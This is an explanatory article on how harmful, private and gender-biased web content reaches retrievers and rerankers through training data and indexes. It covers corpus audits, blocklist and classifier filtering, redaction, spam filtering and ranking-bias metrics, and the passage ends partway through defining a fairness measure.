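# Harmful, private and biased content in retrieval corpora: how it affects trained retrievers and rerankers, and the safeguards

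## How retrievers and rerankers learn from web text

A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that a search system learns from or searches. Most large ones come from the public web, so they include home addresses, health records, instructions for doing harm, and the ordinary prejudices of the people who wrote the pages. Search engines rank these documents with trained models. A retriever picks a small set of candidates for a query from the whole collection, and a slower, more exact reranker puts them in order. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents retrieved this way in its prompt and answers from them.

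Unwanted web content can affect search results in two ways, which people often confuse. The system may return a bad page because it is in the collection and matches the query. Or a model may have learned in training to rank one kind of page above another that answers the query just as well. Deleting a page keeps it out of the results but does not remove a tendency the model has already learned. Both problems can arise without an attacker, from pages that a crawler collects in the ordinary way. Corpus poisoning, where someone plants documents to manipulate the rankings, is a separate subject with its own literature.

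### Retriever, then reranker

BM25, the oldest kind of retriever still in wide use, is a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long documents lose some of their score for their length. BM25 has a couple of constants to set, but it learns nothing from examples of good results. It fails when the query and the document use different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, where the passage with the answer uses the word "villain".

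A dense retriever gets round this by turning texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A neural network encodes the query and, separately, the document, hence the other name for it, bi-encoder. ("Embedding model" means the same thing.) The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

The retriever scores a document by multiplying its vector and the query's vector entry by entry and adding up the products. The document's vector does not depend on the query, so the operator can compute it in advance for every document in the index, the collection that the deployed system searches. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million Wikipedia passages. On real Google questions, the top 20 passages their retriever returned contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

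A retriever or reranker starts as a backbone, a language model such as BERT that has already been pretrained on a large body of general text. It is then trained on queries and documents. A small amount of this training can be enough, as one dense retriever outperformed BM25 after training on 1,000 question-passage pairs.

Most rerankers are cross-encoders, which read the query and one candidate document together as a single text and output one relevance score. This lets the model relate every word of the query to every word of the document. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes a cross-encoder that beat the previous best system on a standard test by 27% in relative terms. Because the scores can't be computed before the query arrives, a cross-encoder scores only the hundred or thousand candidates that the retriever returns. The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose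 language model to rank the candidates for the query. This requires no relevance labels, but the model's preferences then come from its own training.

Two common measures of ranking quality are mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). MRR is the average, over all test queries, of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result. nDCG adds up the relevance of the results, with less weight for lower ranks, and divides by the total for the best possible ordering. A suffix such as "@10" means that only the first ten results count. Both measure only relevance, so a ranker gets full credit for returning a page that contains somebody's private phone number if the page is labelled relevant.

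### One training step

Training begins with a relevance label, a record that a given document answers a given query. That document is the positive. Beside it the trainer sets some negatives, documents that presumably do not answer the query. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech, images and text alike:

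loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the positive, the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and τ is the temperature, a small constant that magnifies differences between scores. The fraction is the model's probability that the positive is the right one.

Suppose a model scores a query's one positive at 0.8 and its two negatives at 0.7 and 0.2. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives 8, 7 and 2. The exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 7, which add up to 4,085. The positive's share of that total is about 0.73, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that share, about 0.31.

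The optimiser now adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and each document's share determines how hard its score is pushed. The positive gets an upward push of (1 − 0.73)/0.1, or 2.7. The negative at 0.7 has a share of 0.27 and gets a downward push of nearly the same size. The negative at 0.2 has a share of about 0.002, so its score hardly moves. This is why trainers look for hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant but are not labelled relevant. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) collects results in which a retriever trained only against other queries' positives reached an MRR@10 of 0.261. The score was 0.299 with hard negatives from BM25 added, and 0.330 when the retriever mined its own mistakes during training.

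The training step makes no reference to meaning. Suppose the positive and the negative at 0.7 both answer the query, but the positive is in smooth, edited prose and the negative is in clumsy prose. The optimiser still has to separate them, and one way is to give more weight to whatever in the vectors correlates with smooth prose. If both documents were smooth, the upward and downward pushes on that weight would almost cancel. Over millions of steps, a feature that is more common in positives than in negatives therefore gains weight, whether or not it has anything to do with relevance.

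The size of the effect follows from van den Oord and colleagues' result in the original paper. They showed that the score which minimises the loss rises with the ratio of an item's probability among the positives to its probability among the negatives. If 60% of positives and 40% of negatives have some feature, and the feature is independent of everything else, having it multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and lacking it multiplies the ratio by two thirds. The ratios of two otherwise identical documents therefore differ by a factor of 2.25. At a temperature of 0.1, that is a difference in similarity of 0.1 × ln 2.25, or about 0.08, which is close to the 0.1 between the right answer and the near miss in the worked example.

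Real models need not reach this ideal, but there is good experimental evidence that they move towards it. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested a feature clearly distinct from relevance, the position of the answer in the document. They had a language model write queries about Wikipedia articles so that the answer fell in the first, middle or last third. They then fine-tuned eight different backbones on about 41,000 examples per run, changing only the mix of positions. All eight came to favour the position that their training data favoured. One of them, Qwen3-0.6B, scored an nDCG@10 of 0.672 on answers near the start of a passage after training on beginnings, and 0.415 after training on endings. For answers far into the passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. An even mix reduced sensitivity to position by 57%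 to 87% on that test, compared with the worst skewed mix. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in a production system is an open question because the queries were synthetic and the training used no hard negatives.

In the same study, the models trained on beginnings had the best average score on three standard test sets, 0.393 against 0.345 for the even mix. But in two of the three sets, the evidence also sits near the beginning. A benchmark with the same skew as the training data makes the skewed model look like the better one.

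The same can happen to rerankers. *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes training them with InfoNCE too, on hard negatives that the first-stage retriever ranked highly. The retriever's rankings therefore affect what the reranker learns to reject. Rerankers also influence retrievers, since many retrievers now learn from a cross-encoder's scores as well as human labels.

### What the models train on

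MS MARCO is the dominant dataset for training retrievers and rerankers. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built it at Microsoft, starting with about a million anonymised questions from the logs of the search engine Bing. For each question, Bing fetched about ten passages from the web. Human editors looked at them in ranked order, wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used, and those marks serve as the relevance labels. The ranking collection pools all the fetched passages, about 8.8 million, and its training set has around 500,000 labelled queries, usually with one positive passage each.

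Bing's ranking determined which passages the editors saw. The editors did not have to mark every good passage, and Bajaj and colleagues call the labels incomplete. *RocketQA* (2020), which describes a retriever trained on this data, estimated that 70% of the unlabelled passages a retriever ranks at the top are relevant, according to Wischounig and colleagues. A "negative" in MS MARCO is often just a passage that no editor picked, so the labels can reflect whatever leads editors to pick one good passage over another. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that the labelled passages are more fluent on average than the rest of the collection, measured by how easily a language model predicts their words. The evidence also tends to come early in the document, and the labels have a gender skew.

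Many models still train on MS MARCO because few public datasets are as large. Deep networks need tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled queries, and having people match each one to a document among millions is slow and expensive. Microsoft offers the set free for non-commercial research and ran a public leaderboard on it, and popular software includes scripts and ready-made models for it. Recent work continues to use it. *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) fine-tuned a current-generation embedding model on the set and raised its MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.317 to 0.379. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) used 140,000 of its queries as seeds for synthetic training data. A skew in MS MARCO is therefore likely to appear in many models at once, including ones that share no code or backbone.

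Other sources cover a wider range of text. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) drew ClueWeb22, a crawl of ten billion pages, from a commercial search engine's index after spam and adult-content filtering. They sampled pages using a model's prediction of how likely each was to satisfy a searcher who clicked on it, taking 200 million from the most popular part of the web, 1.8 billion from the regularly visited part, and 8 billion from the tail. MS MARCO passages, by contrast, are the top results from one question-answering system, and Overwijk and colleagues consider them very unlike the web at large.

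ClueWeb22 has no relevance labels of its own. *MS MARCO Web Search* (Chen, Buractaon and colleagues, 2024) added them by linking ClueWeb22 pages to about ten million filtered Bing queries in 93 languages, using clicks as the labels. Clicks are plentiful and free, but people can only click on results Bing showed them, so Bing's existing ranking affects what a model trained on those clicks learns.

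Web-mined text pairs are collected without relevance judgments or clicks. The training mix of *UIBK-Embedding* (2026), a recent embedding model, combines 1.56 million queries from MS MARCO and other labelled sets with some 560,000 pairs taken from the structure of websites and papers: duplicate questions on Quora, StackExchange questions with their answers, scientific abstracts with the abstracts of papers they cite, and 39,000 Reddit posts each with a reply. A Reddit reply counts as relevant because somebody posted it under the original post, and no one judged whether it was accurate or civil. Outsiders can inspect these sources, but *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) was trained partly on non-public datasets that its developers' contracts forbid them to disclose. An outside auditor of such a model can examine only its behaviour.

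### Three routes, and how to tell them apart

Web content can thus affect a ranking through the backbone's pretraining text, through the training corpus (the documents, queries and labels used in later training) or through the index. Pretraining text leaves associations in the weights before any training on relevance labels. In the position experiment, some backbones favoured the start of a document and others the end before any retrieval training, and the fine-tuning data mostly overrode these preferences. The experiment does not show whether fine-tuning would also override associations about groups of people. The index may have nothing in common with the other two sources, for example when a company runs a retriever trained on MS MARCO over its personnel files.

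Surfacing occurs when a system returns unwanted content because that content is in the index and matches the query. A learned preference is a tendency, stored in the model's weights, to rank one kind of document above another of equal relevance. It comes from pretraining or from the training corpus, so it remains when the model is used with a different index.

A researcher can show surfacing by removing the page from the index and rerunning the query without changing the model's weights. Running BM25, a ranking formula that needs no training, over the original index also helps. If BM25 returns the same page at about the same rank, there is little left to attribute to the learned weights.

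Testing for a learned preference requires the opposite approach, keeping the index fixed and comparing documents that differ in one respect. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) ran such controlled comparisons and found that retrievers favoured short documents, early mentions, repeated names and literal word matches. When several of these preferences worked against the document containing the answer, retrievers ranked it above a synthetic document without the answer less than 10% of the time. These comparisons can show that a preference exists but not where it came from. Finding its source requires changing the training, as Yu and colleagues did with their position mixes, or comparing the same backbone before and after fine-tuning, as Huang and colleagues did for machine-written text.

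Skewed search results are weak evidence that the retriever itself is biased. If an index holds nine hostile pages about a group and one neutral page, all equally on topic, a retriever with no preference will return mostly hostile pages. Even a feature that the vectors clearly encode may not be the cause of a skew. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 copies of one retriever from different random starting points and found that retrieval quality differed between queries about women and queries about men. The vectors strongly encoded gender, but the gap remained when the researchers removed that information, so they concluded that it came from the queries or the corpus. The 25 copies also differed considerably on standard benchmarks despite having the same training losses, so a before-and-after comparison based on a single training run is somewhat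 unreliable.

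## What web corpora contain and what filters remove

Most published audits of web text examine the corpora that developers use to pretrain language models, so they describe the data behind a retriever's backbone. They are evidence only by analogy about the documents and labels used in later retrieval training, but the analogy is fairly close because both kinds of collection come from crawls of the public web.

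### Personal information in pretraining text

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, searched two corpora that were standard at the time. C4 has 365 million English documents from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. The Pile combines 22 smaller datasets, including research papers, legal texts and film subtitles, into 211 million documents. The researchers searched every document with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with trained models, and with regular expressions, which specify text patterns such as nine digits in groups of three, two and four.

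They then checked 200 C4 detections of each type from each tool by hand. Each detection's score is its overlap with real personal information, so an exact match scores 100% and a false alarm scores zero.

| Type | Presidio detections, C4 | Presidio detections, the Pile | Accuracy, Presidio | Accuracy, regular expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 23.2 million | 94.4% | 90.9% |
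| Email address | 9.1 million | 13.3 million | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| US Social Security number | 2.4 million | 12.5 million | 46.3% | 24.7% |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 15.0 million | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Credit card number | 61,000 | 742,000 | 13.1% | 11.9% |
| International bank account number (IBAN) | 4,800 | 7,600 | 98.5% | 15.2% |
| Personal name | 1.4 billion | 3.3 billion | 52.3% | not attempted |

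C4 therefore contains millions of genuine phone numbers and email addresses. The counts for Social Security and credit card numbers are much less reliable, because most long strings of digits on the web are neither. In the Pile, the regular expressions flagged 19.1 million strings as credit card numbers, while Presidio flagged 742,000.

Check digits probably explain part of this. The last digit of a credit card number is a checksum on the others, so one random string of digits in ten passes. An IBAN has two check digits, calculated modulo 97, so only about one random string in a hundred passes. A tool that tests check digits can therefore be right about nearly all the IBANs it flags and still be wrong about most of the card numbers. None of these figures covers what the detectors missed. Measuring that would have required annotating whole documents.

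The researchers also read the 100 C4 documents with the most detections (999 to 6,888 each). Thirty-one were bulk lists of mobile numbers with the owners' full names. Eight were US voter records with names, addresses and voter numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions with account numbers but no names. Another 13 were family trees or lists of companies' IP addresses. In the remaining 43, the detections were false alarms, such as ISBNs, product codes and map coordinates.

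Documents like these are rare. About 98% of the documents with any personal information had six detections or fewer. Deleting a few sites would remove the worst lists, but most of the personal information consists of isolated phone numbers and email addresses on otherwise ordinary pages.

### What is left after cleaning

C4's builders did not try to remove personal information. The builders of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, discarded images and captions that their filters flagged as toxic or sexual. They also recorded the position of every detected face so that the download script blurs these faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited what remained. Because CommonPool is an image-text dataset, their findings apply more to web scraping in general than to text retrieval.

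Researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million samples, and used character-recognition software to extract text from the images. They flagged possible personal data using keywords and Presidio, then checked it by hand because many of Presidio's detections were false. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's.

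To count résumés, the researchers ran a keyword search that returned 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The researchers then looked for the applicants online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, university and graduation year. This left 168 samples, which scales to between 136,000 and 200,000 images in the full dataset (95% confidence interval). Some of the documents gave the applicant's disability or criminal record, or their children's dates of birth. The estimate is a lower bound because the keywords do not find every résumé and some applicants have no public profile to match.

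Hong and colleagues estimate that the face blurring also misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so if an applicant took down one copy, the next crawl could still collect another.

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2 and found much better results for one kind of personal data. The builders of this pretraining corpus applied one automatic recipe to more than a thousand languages. The researchers gave a language-model agent read-only tools to query the 26.5 million Slovak documents. The agent could run unlimited counts but could open only 300 documents per run. It wrote a rule for each defect it suspected, and a native speaker judged a blind sample of the documents that the rule selected.

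FineWeb2's pipeline replaces personal data with placeholders. Šuppa and colleagues found placeholders in 3.74% of sampled documents and a surviving email address in 0.009%. Over the whole Slovak corpus, those rates would mean about 990,000 documents with placeholders and 2,400 with a surviving email address. Redaction clearly works for email addresses, but they are the easiest kind of personal data to match, as the C4 figures show. The result is therefore little evidence of how well redaction works for names or medical details.

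The pipeline was less effective at removing junk. One content farm on two free hosting domains produced 1.4 million documents, which made up 5.32% of the corpus and 38.7% of one crawl from early 2023. Its machine-generated pages were fluent Slovak and not near-duplicates of each other, so 86.6% of them would have passed even stricter thresholds. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages (74%) defective, compared with 8% of a random sample of the corpus. The agent also found adult spam in up to 0.39% of documents. All of it was in documents with at least three matches to a profanity list, and the corpus includes these match counts.

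The agent may not have been necessary. When the same model just read 300 documents with low language-identification scores, it produced four rules that held up, more than any of the three agent runs produced, at less than half the cost.

Cleaning a public collection does not remove private data from copies people have already made. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses in a popular benchmark of scanned tobacco-industry documents that lawsuits had made public. A de-identified version is now the default, but people had already downloaded and mirrored the original widely.

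### The collections that train retrievers

A short literature search in late 2026 found no comparable audit of the main retrieval collections. Nobody seems to have published counts of personal, toxic or adult content in MS MARCO, ClueWeb22 or BEIR, a suite of test collections for retrievers. On Hugging Face, a platform that distributes datasets, the card for MS MARCO's passage-ranking data has headings for personal information and biases, with "More Information Needed" under each.

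*SentinelRAG* (2026) comes closest to an audit, though its subject is a method for protecting the copyright of RAG databases. It reports how many documents were flagged as risky in four retrieval collections: 22 in MS MARCO, 62 in a financial collection, 49 in a nutritional one and 5 in a set of Wikipedia passages. The categories are kinds of misinformation, such as dubious medical or tax advice, so they leave out personal data, abuse and pornography. A count as small as 22 presumably comes from a sample of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, so these figures don't give an overall rate.

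Overwijk and colleagues do not report how much their spam and adult filters removed when they built ClueWeb22, or how many websites they excluded by hand because they considered them to be mainly about personal information. Excluding whole sites can remove online directories of private individuals, but not a home address in a forum thread or a local news story.

Small collections can be checked more closely. The data for *BRIGHT* (2024), a benchmark of queries that take reasoning to answer, was collected by hand, and all of it was reviewed for personal information and offensive content. Ten billion pages cannot be reviewed this way, so the builders of large corpora rely on automatic filters, and each kind of filter removes some text it should have kept.

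### Blocking by web address

The filter that needs the least computing looks only at a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes one in detail. The team checked addresses first when building a pretraining corpus of five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, because later steps need far more computing.

The first rule was a blocklist of 4.6 million domains from UT1, a list that a French university maintains and schools use to control internet access. Nearly 99% of the entries are pornographic or erotic sites. Phishing and malware account for about 42,000 entries, gambling for about 1,400, and hate and racism for 390, so applying the list removes very little hate speech.

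The second rule scored the words in the address itself, using three lists. A word on the strictest list blocked the page even as part of a longer string, since some sites break up adult keywords to get past filters. A word on the middle list blocked it only if the word appeared whole. Words on the mildest list, such as "webcam", blocked it only if at least two of them appeared. Penedo and colleagues kept ambiguous fragments off the strictest list, because a short rude word can be part of a name like "Massachusetts".

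In a test on 832 million pages, the blocklist matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. A check of every address with more than 4,000 matches found some harmless ones, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they were so large that they accounted for a significant part of everything blocked. Checking the most frequent matches by hand therefore takes little work and catches the errors that wrongly block the most pages, though it won't catch a small site listed by mistake.

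Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, applied the adult section of the UT1 blocklist to OSCAR, another corpus from Common Crawl. It flagged 32,870 of 52 million French documents. About 3.2% of the flagged documents came from a single LGBTQI+ site, tetu.com. The researchers read the first 100 flagged documents and judged 23 of them not to be pornographic. Two of the 23 were from LGBTQI+ sites, and most of the others were on domains that had probably hosted adult sites before changing hands.

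The list also seems to miss a lot. It flagged only 0.06% of the French documents, whereas an earlier audit found a larger share of adult content in a previous version of OSCAR. Abadji and colleagues kept every document and added the flag as an annotation, so users can decide what to filter out and can still keep the LGBTQI+ pages.

### Blocking by content

Filters can also check a page's text. C4's builders dropped every document that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Using a different and more detailed word list, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the remaining text had only 47 matches for offensive words unrelated to any group, but 158,000 for possibly offensive mentions of minorities. The filter had removed almost all the general swearing but missed many possible slurs. C4 was the only corpus in that study with an explicit filter for toxic content.

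The rule also removes inoffensive pages. A page about breast cancer or a court judgment in a sexual assault case may need words on the list. A 2021 analysis by Dodge and colleagues found that C4's rule had removed medical and legal text, and Penedo and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for not filtering RefinedWeb by content. Losing medical text is a serious problem for a search system because people often search for medical information. Health is the most common topic in ClueWeb22, which favours pages likely to satisfy searchers.

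A trained classifier can take context into account. It learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score, and the operator removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. *StreamingQA* (2022), a benchmark of questions about news articles, used Perspective, a service with separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, sexual content and attacks on identity. News is hard to filter because an accurate report of a crime can be graphic, and an article that isn't abusive can quote someone who is. The benchmark's developers wanted to catch most of the toxic questions without discarding too many harmless ones. A check of 1,000 questions after filtering suggested that 0.5% were still toxic.

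Classifiers tend to remove harmless text by and about minorities. Penedo and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues (2021) on this problem and, because of it, used a toxicity classifier only to help choose words for their address lists. The likely cause is the same as for a retriever's learned preferences. If abusive training examples mention a group more often than harmless ones do, the group's name alone raises the toxicity score.

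Different detectors can also rank corpora differently. In *What's In My Big Data?*, a classifier ranked OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as the most toxic corpus, while a word list ranked peS2o, a collection of academic papers, first. A figure such as "2% toxic" therefore means little unless the detector is named.

Over-filtering can produce bias. If a filter deletes a support forum for gay teenagers and keeps a hostile essay about them, the remaining text about them is more hostile than it was before filtering. A backbone pretrained on the filtered corpus learns associations from this text, and a search engine that indexes the corpus has fewer sympathetic pages to return.

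### Redacting personal data

The usual way to handle personal information is to keep the page and replace the sensitive string with a placeholder, which preserves the rest of the text for training. FineWeb2's email figures show that this can work on a large scale. How well it works for other identifiers depends on how regular their format is. Pattern matching is almost enough for phone numbers and email addresses, but most of the strings that Presidio flagged as Social Security numbers in C4 were false positives.

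False alarms matter more in a search corpus than in pretraining text. Subramani and colleagues' detectors mistook patent numbers for Social Security numbers and map coordinates for bank accounts. Replacing a product code with a placeholder does little harm to a language model, but someone who searches for that code will no longer find the page.

Names are even harder to redact. Presidio marked about four per document in C4, and only about half of those were correct. Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to decide which names to remove, since a corpus without names would be useless for questions about politicians, scientists or footballers. Redaction is therefore mostly limited to strings with a fixed format, so it would miss a sentence saying that a named teacher in a small town is being treated for depression.

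Hong and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that partially redacting personal data may also lead a model to memorise more of what is left, though how much of that data a working system leaks is a separate question.

### Filtering the queries

Queries can be as sensitive as pages. People search for their own names, their neighbours and their symptoms, and a search log links all of these to one person. To build MS MARCO Web Search, Chen and colleagues started from a year of Bing logs and removed queries that contained personal information or offensive or adult content, as well as queries with no click on a ClueWeb22 page.

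They also removed any query that fewer than K users had entered. They do not disclose K but call it "a high value". This threshold protects privacy without having to recognise personal data. For example, a query that combines a private person's name with an illness probably comes from very few people, so the threshold would remove it.

Unusual queries, such as those about a rare disease or in a language with few Bing users, are less likely to reach the threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their queries differ slightly from real ones as a result, but do not report how the difference varies by topic or language.

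These filters apply to the queries and leave the ClueWeb22 documents unchanged, which may have an unintended effect on training. Only 7.77% of the documents in the smaller version of the dataset are labelled relevant to any query, so the rest can appear in training only as negatives. Because adult and offensive queries have been removed, any adult or offensive pages still in the collection will rarely be positives. The usual training loss reduces the weight of features found mainly in negatives, so the model should learn to rank these pages lower, along with harmless pages that resemble them, such as advice on sexual health. No measurement has yet confirmed this prediction, which is based on the loss function.

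### Spam filtering on ClueWeb09

Filtering does not always make search less useful. The best-known case is from 2010, before dense retrievers. ClueWeb09, a predecessor of ClueWeb22, had about 500 million English pages. Research groups had tested their search methods on it in an annual competition run by TREC, a US evaluation programme, and on average only a quarter of the top ten results were relevant.

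In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) judged the top-ten results from two unrelated search methods by hand. They found that 81% of the results from one method and 64% from the other were spam, which they defined broadly to include any junk page unlikely to be relevant to any query.

They then built a simple classifier that added up a learned weight for each distinct four-byte sequence in a page. They trained three versions. The first used an older collection of British websites with spam labels, and the second used 756 pages that the researchers had judged in just over two hours. The third used no human labels. Instead, they ran the most popular searches of 2008, beginning with "britney spears", and counted every top result as spam, assuming that spammers target popular searches. A standard PC scored the whole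 collection in about 48 hours.

The combined score of the three was the most accurate. The researchers used it to discard the worst-scoring 70% of pages from the results already submitted in 37 competition entries. The average share of relevant pages in the top ten rose from 0.25 to 0.42, and 36 of the 37 entries improved. The exception had returned only Wikipedia pages, which contain no spam. One basic method rose from 0.08, the worst score of all, to 0.44, higher than any unfiltered entry. Discarding pages at random had no such effect.

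Cormack and colleagues also tried moving suspected spam down the results list without deleting it. This raised the average share of relevant pages in the top 30 results from 0.26 to 0.39, and a good page with a bad spam score could still appear lower down.

Precision improved in the 2010 experiment because spam is almost never what the searcher wants. The filter was nearly as good at picking out irrelevant pages as it was at picking out spam. Filtering personal or hateful content can't be expected to improve precision in the same way, because those pages may answer the query. If a stalker searches for a woman's home address, a page containing it is highly relevant, and removing that page lowers the measured quality of the search.

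### Why training and search need different filters

Cormack and colleagues filtered the collection that people were searching, while Penedo and colleagues filtered text for training a model. The methods overlap, but neither filter replaces the other. A bad page can still appear in the results if only the training data was filtered, and removing that page from the index does not change the model's weights.

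Missed content also matters more in an index than in training data. One home address missed among hundreds of millions of training documents has a negligible effect on how the model ranks, although the model might still memorise it. If the address remains in an index, the next person to search for the resident's name may find it. An index filter therefore has to catch nearly every serious case, however rare.

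When a training filter wrongly removes a single page, little is lost, because many similar pages remain. Errors do more damage when they concentrate on one topic or group, as when a pornography blocklist includes LGBTQI+ sites, because the model then trains on too little of that kind of text. Developers therefore need to check whether a training filter's errors fall evenly across topics and groups. When an index filter wrongly removes a page, no query can retrieve it, and its owner may never learn why.

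Some material belongs in the training data even though it should not appear in the results. A reranker meant to rank abusive pages below civil ones needs examples of both in training, with the abusive pages as negatives. If a filter removes all abuse before training, the reranker has no examples from which to learn the difference.

The operator of an index can delete a page on the day someone complains, update the blocklist every week, or add a further check on live results. A training filter has to work before training starts, and its mistakes stay in the weights until somebody retrains or edits the model. The web also changes after a dataset is released. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool about two years after its release, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, in many cases because the site was refusing access, but the captions were still in the dataset.

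## Gender bias from relevance labels to ranked results

After filters select the pages a model trains on, relevance labels determine which of them it learns to rank highly. Research on social bias in these labels has focused on gender and on the MS MARCO dataset. Nearly all of it treats gender as binary, largely because the methods depend on English word pairs such as "he" and "she".

### Gender in the relevance labels

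In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021) used a BERT classifier to sort 51,827 MS MARCO queries by gender. Questions about Oprah Winfrey or pregnancy, for example, count as female. The classifier, which agreed with human annotators 86% of the time, found 48,200 neutral queries, 2,222 male and 1,405 female, or almost 1.6 male queries for each female one.

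The researchers took 1,405 female queries and 1,405 male queries and ran the passages labelled relevant to them through LIWC, a program that counts words from psychological categories such as anger or achievement. The passages for female queries contained more negative emotion overall, including more anxiety and sadness. Those for male queries contained more anger and more language about achievement and power. Some differences went against the usual stereotypes. For example, the passages for female queries also scored higher on words related to reasoning.

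The passages for neutral queries leaned towards neither gender, so the study gives no evidence that MS MARCO's editors favoured passages about men for these queries. The skew is in how the labelled passages describe women and men. The editors may not have caused it, because people ask different things about each gender. An accurate answer to a question about mammograms will probably contain more anxious language than one about a basketball player's championship rings. Comparing the chosen passages with the ones the editors passed over would help to show whether the editors' choices or the questions caused the skew, but Bigdeli and colleagues did not do this.

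In *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) found another difference. Queries about men resemble their relevant passages more closely than queries about women do, as measured by BM25 scores, which depend on shared words. The paper's sample queries suggest why. All five male samples name a man, as in "how tall is jon jones?", and the answer will almost certainly repeat the name. Two of the five female samples are health questions, which a passage can answer in other words.

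Search also works better for the male queries. On 1,405 test queries of each gender, a dense retriever built on the small backbone MiniLM had an MRR@10 of 0.491 for male queries and 0.429 for female queries. BM25 scored 0.278 and 0.228, a relative gap of 22%, compared with 14% for MiniLM. BM25 has no learned weights, so at least part of the disparity must come from the queries and passages. Training seems to matter too, because the gap narrowed after retraining on labels that matched equally closely for both genders.

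### How labels could teach a preference

The usual training loss teaches a model to score passages higher when they have features that are more common in positives than in negatives, so even a slight excess of male words among the positives should raise the scores of passages that contain them. If 22% of positives and 20% of negatives contain male words, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups, then at a temperature of 0.1 containing male words would add about 0.012 to a passage's similarity score. This difference changes the order only when two passages are nearly tied, but near ties are common among the top results for a web query.

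Those percentages are invented. Testing this route would require counting gender words in the negatives as well as the positives, which neither study of the labels did.

Labels could also tie gender to particular topics. If the training passages about leadership are mostly about men, the model may place the topic close to male words and then favour passages about men for gender-neutral questions about leadership. It could similarly learn to favour passages about women for questions about nursing. Averaging over many topics would partly hide these preferences, since those for men and those for women offset each other.

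Seyedsalehi and colleagues make a different argument, that a neural ranker learns most easily from queries worded much like their answers. If those queries are mostly about men, the model learns to match text about men better than text about women. Searches about women would then return worse results, even if the model favored neither male nor female passages on neutral queries.

### Scoring a ranking

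*Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) introduced the standard measures of gender skew. The measures are based on two lists of 32 words each, one male ("he", "man", "him") and one female ("she", "woman", "her"). A document's male and female magnitudes are the amounts of male and female vocabulary it contains.

There are two ways to calculate a magnitude. The count-based version takes the logarithm of the number of times each listed word occurs and adds these up. As the formula is written, a word that occurs only once adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The Boolean version is 1 if any listed word occurs and 0 otherwise.

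Rank Bias is the average difference between the two magnitudes over the top t results for a query:

RaB = (1/t) Σ (male magnitude − female magnitude)

A positive score means a male skew and a negative score a female one. A model's score is the average over all test queries.

In an example list of three results, the first passage mentions only men, the second mentions both men and women, and the third mentions neither. With Boolean magnitudes, the differences are 1 − 0 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 0 = 0. Rank Bias for the three results is 1/3, or 0.33.

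This score would be the same if the male-only passage came last, although people pay more attention to the top of the list. Average Rank Bias accounts for order by calculating Rank Bias after each position and averaging the values. Here, Rank Bias is 1 after the first passage, 1/2 after the second and 1/3 after the third, so the average is 0.61. With the male-only passage in third place, the values are 0, 0 and 1/3, and the average falls to 0.11.

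In *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021) introduced a measure of neutrality called NFaiRR (normalised fairness of retrieval results). It starts with a neutrality score for each document:

neutrality = 1 − |male share − ½| − |female share − ½|

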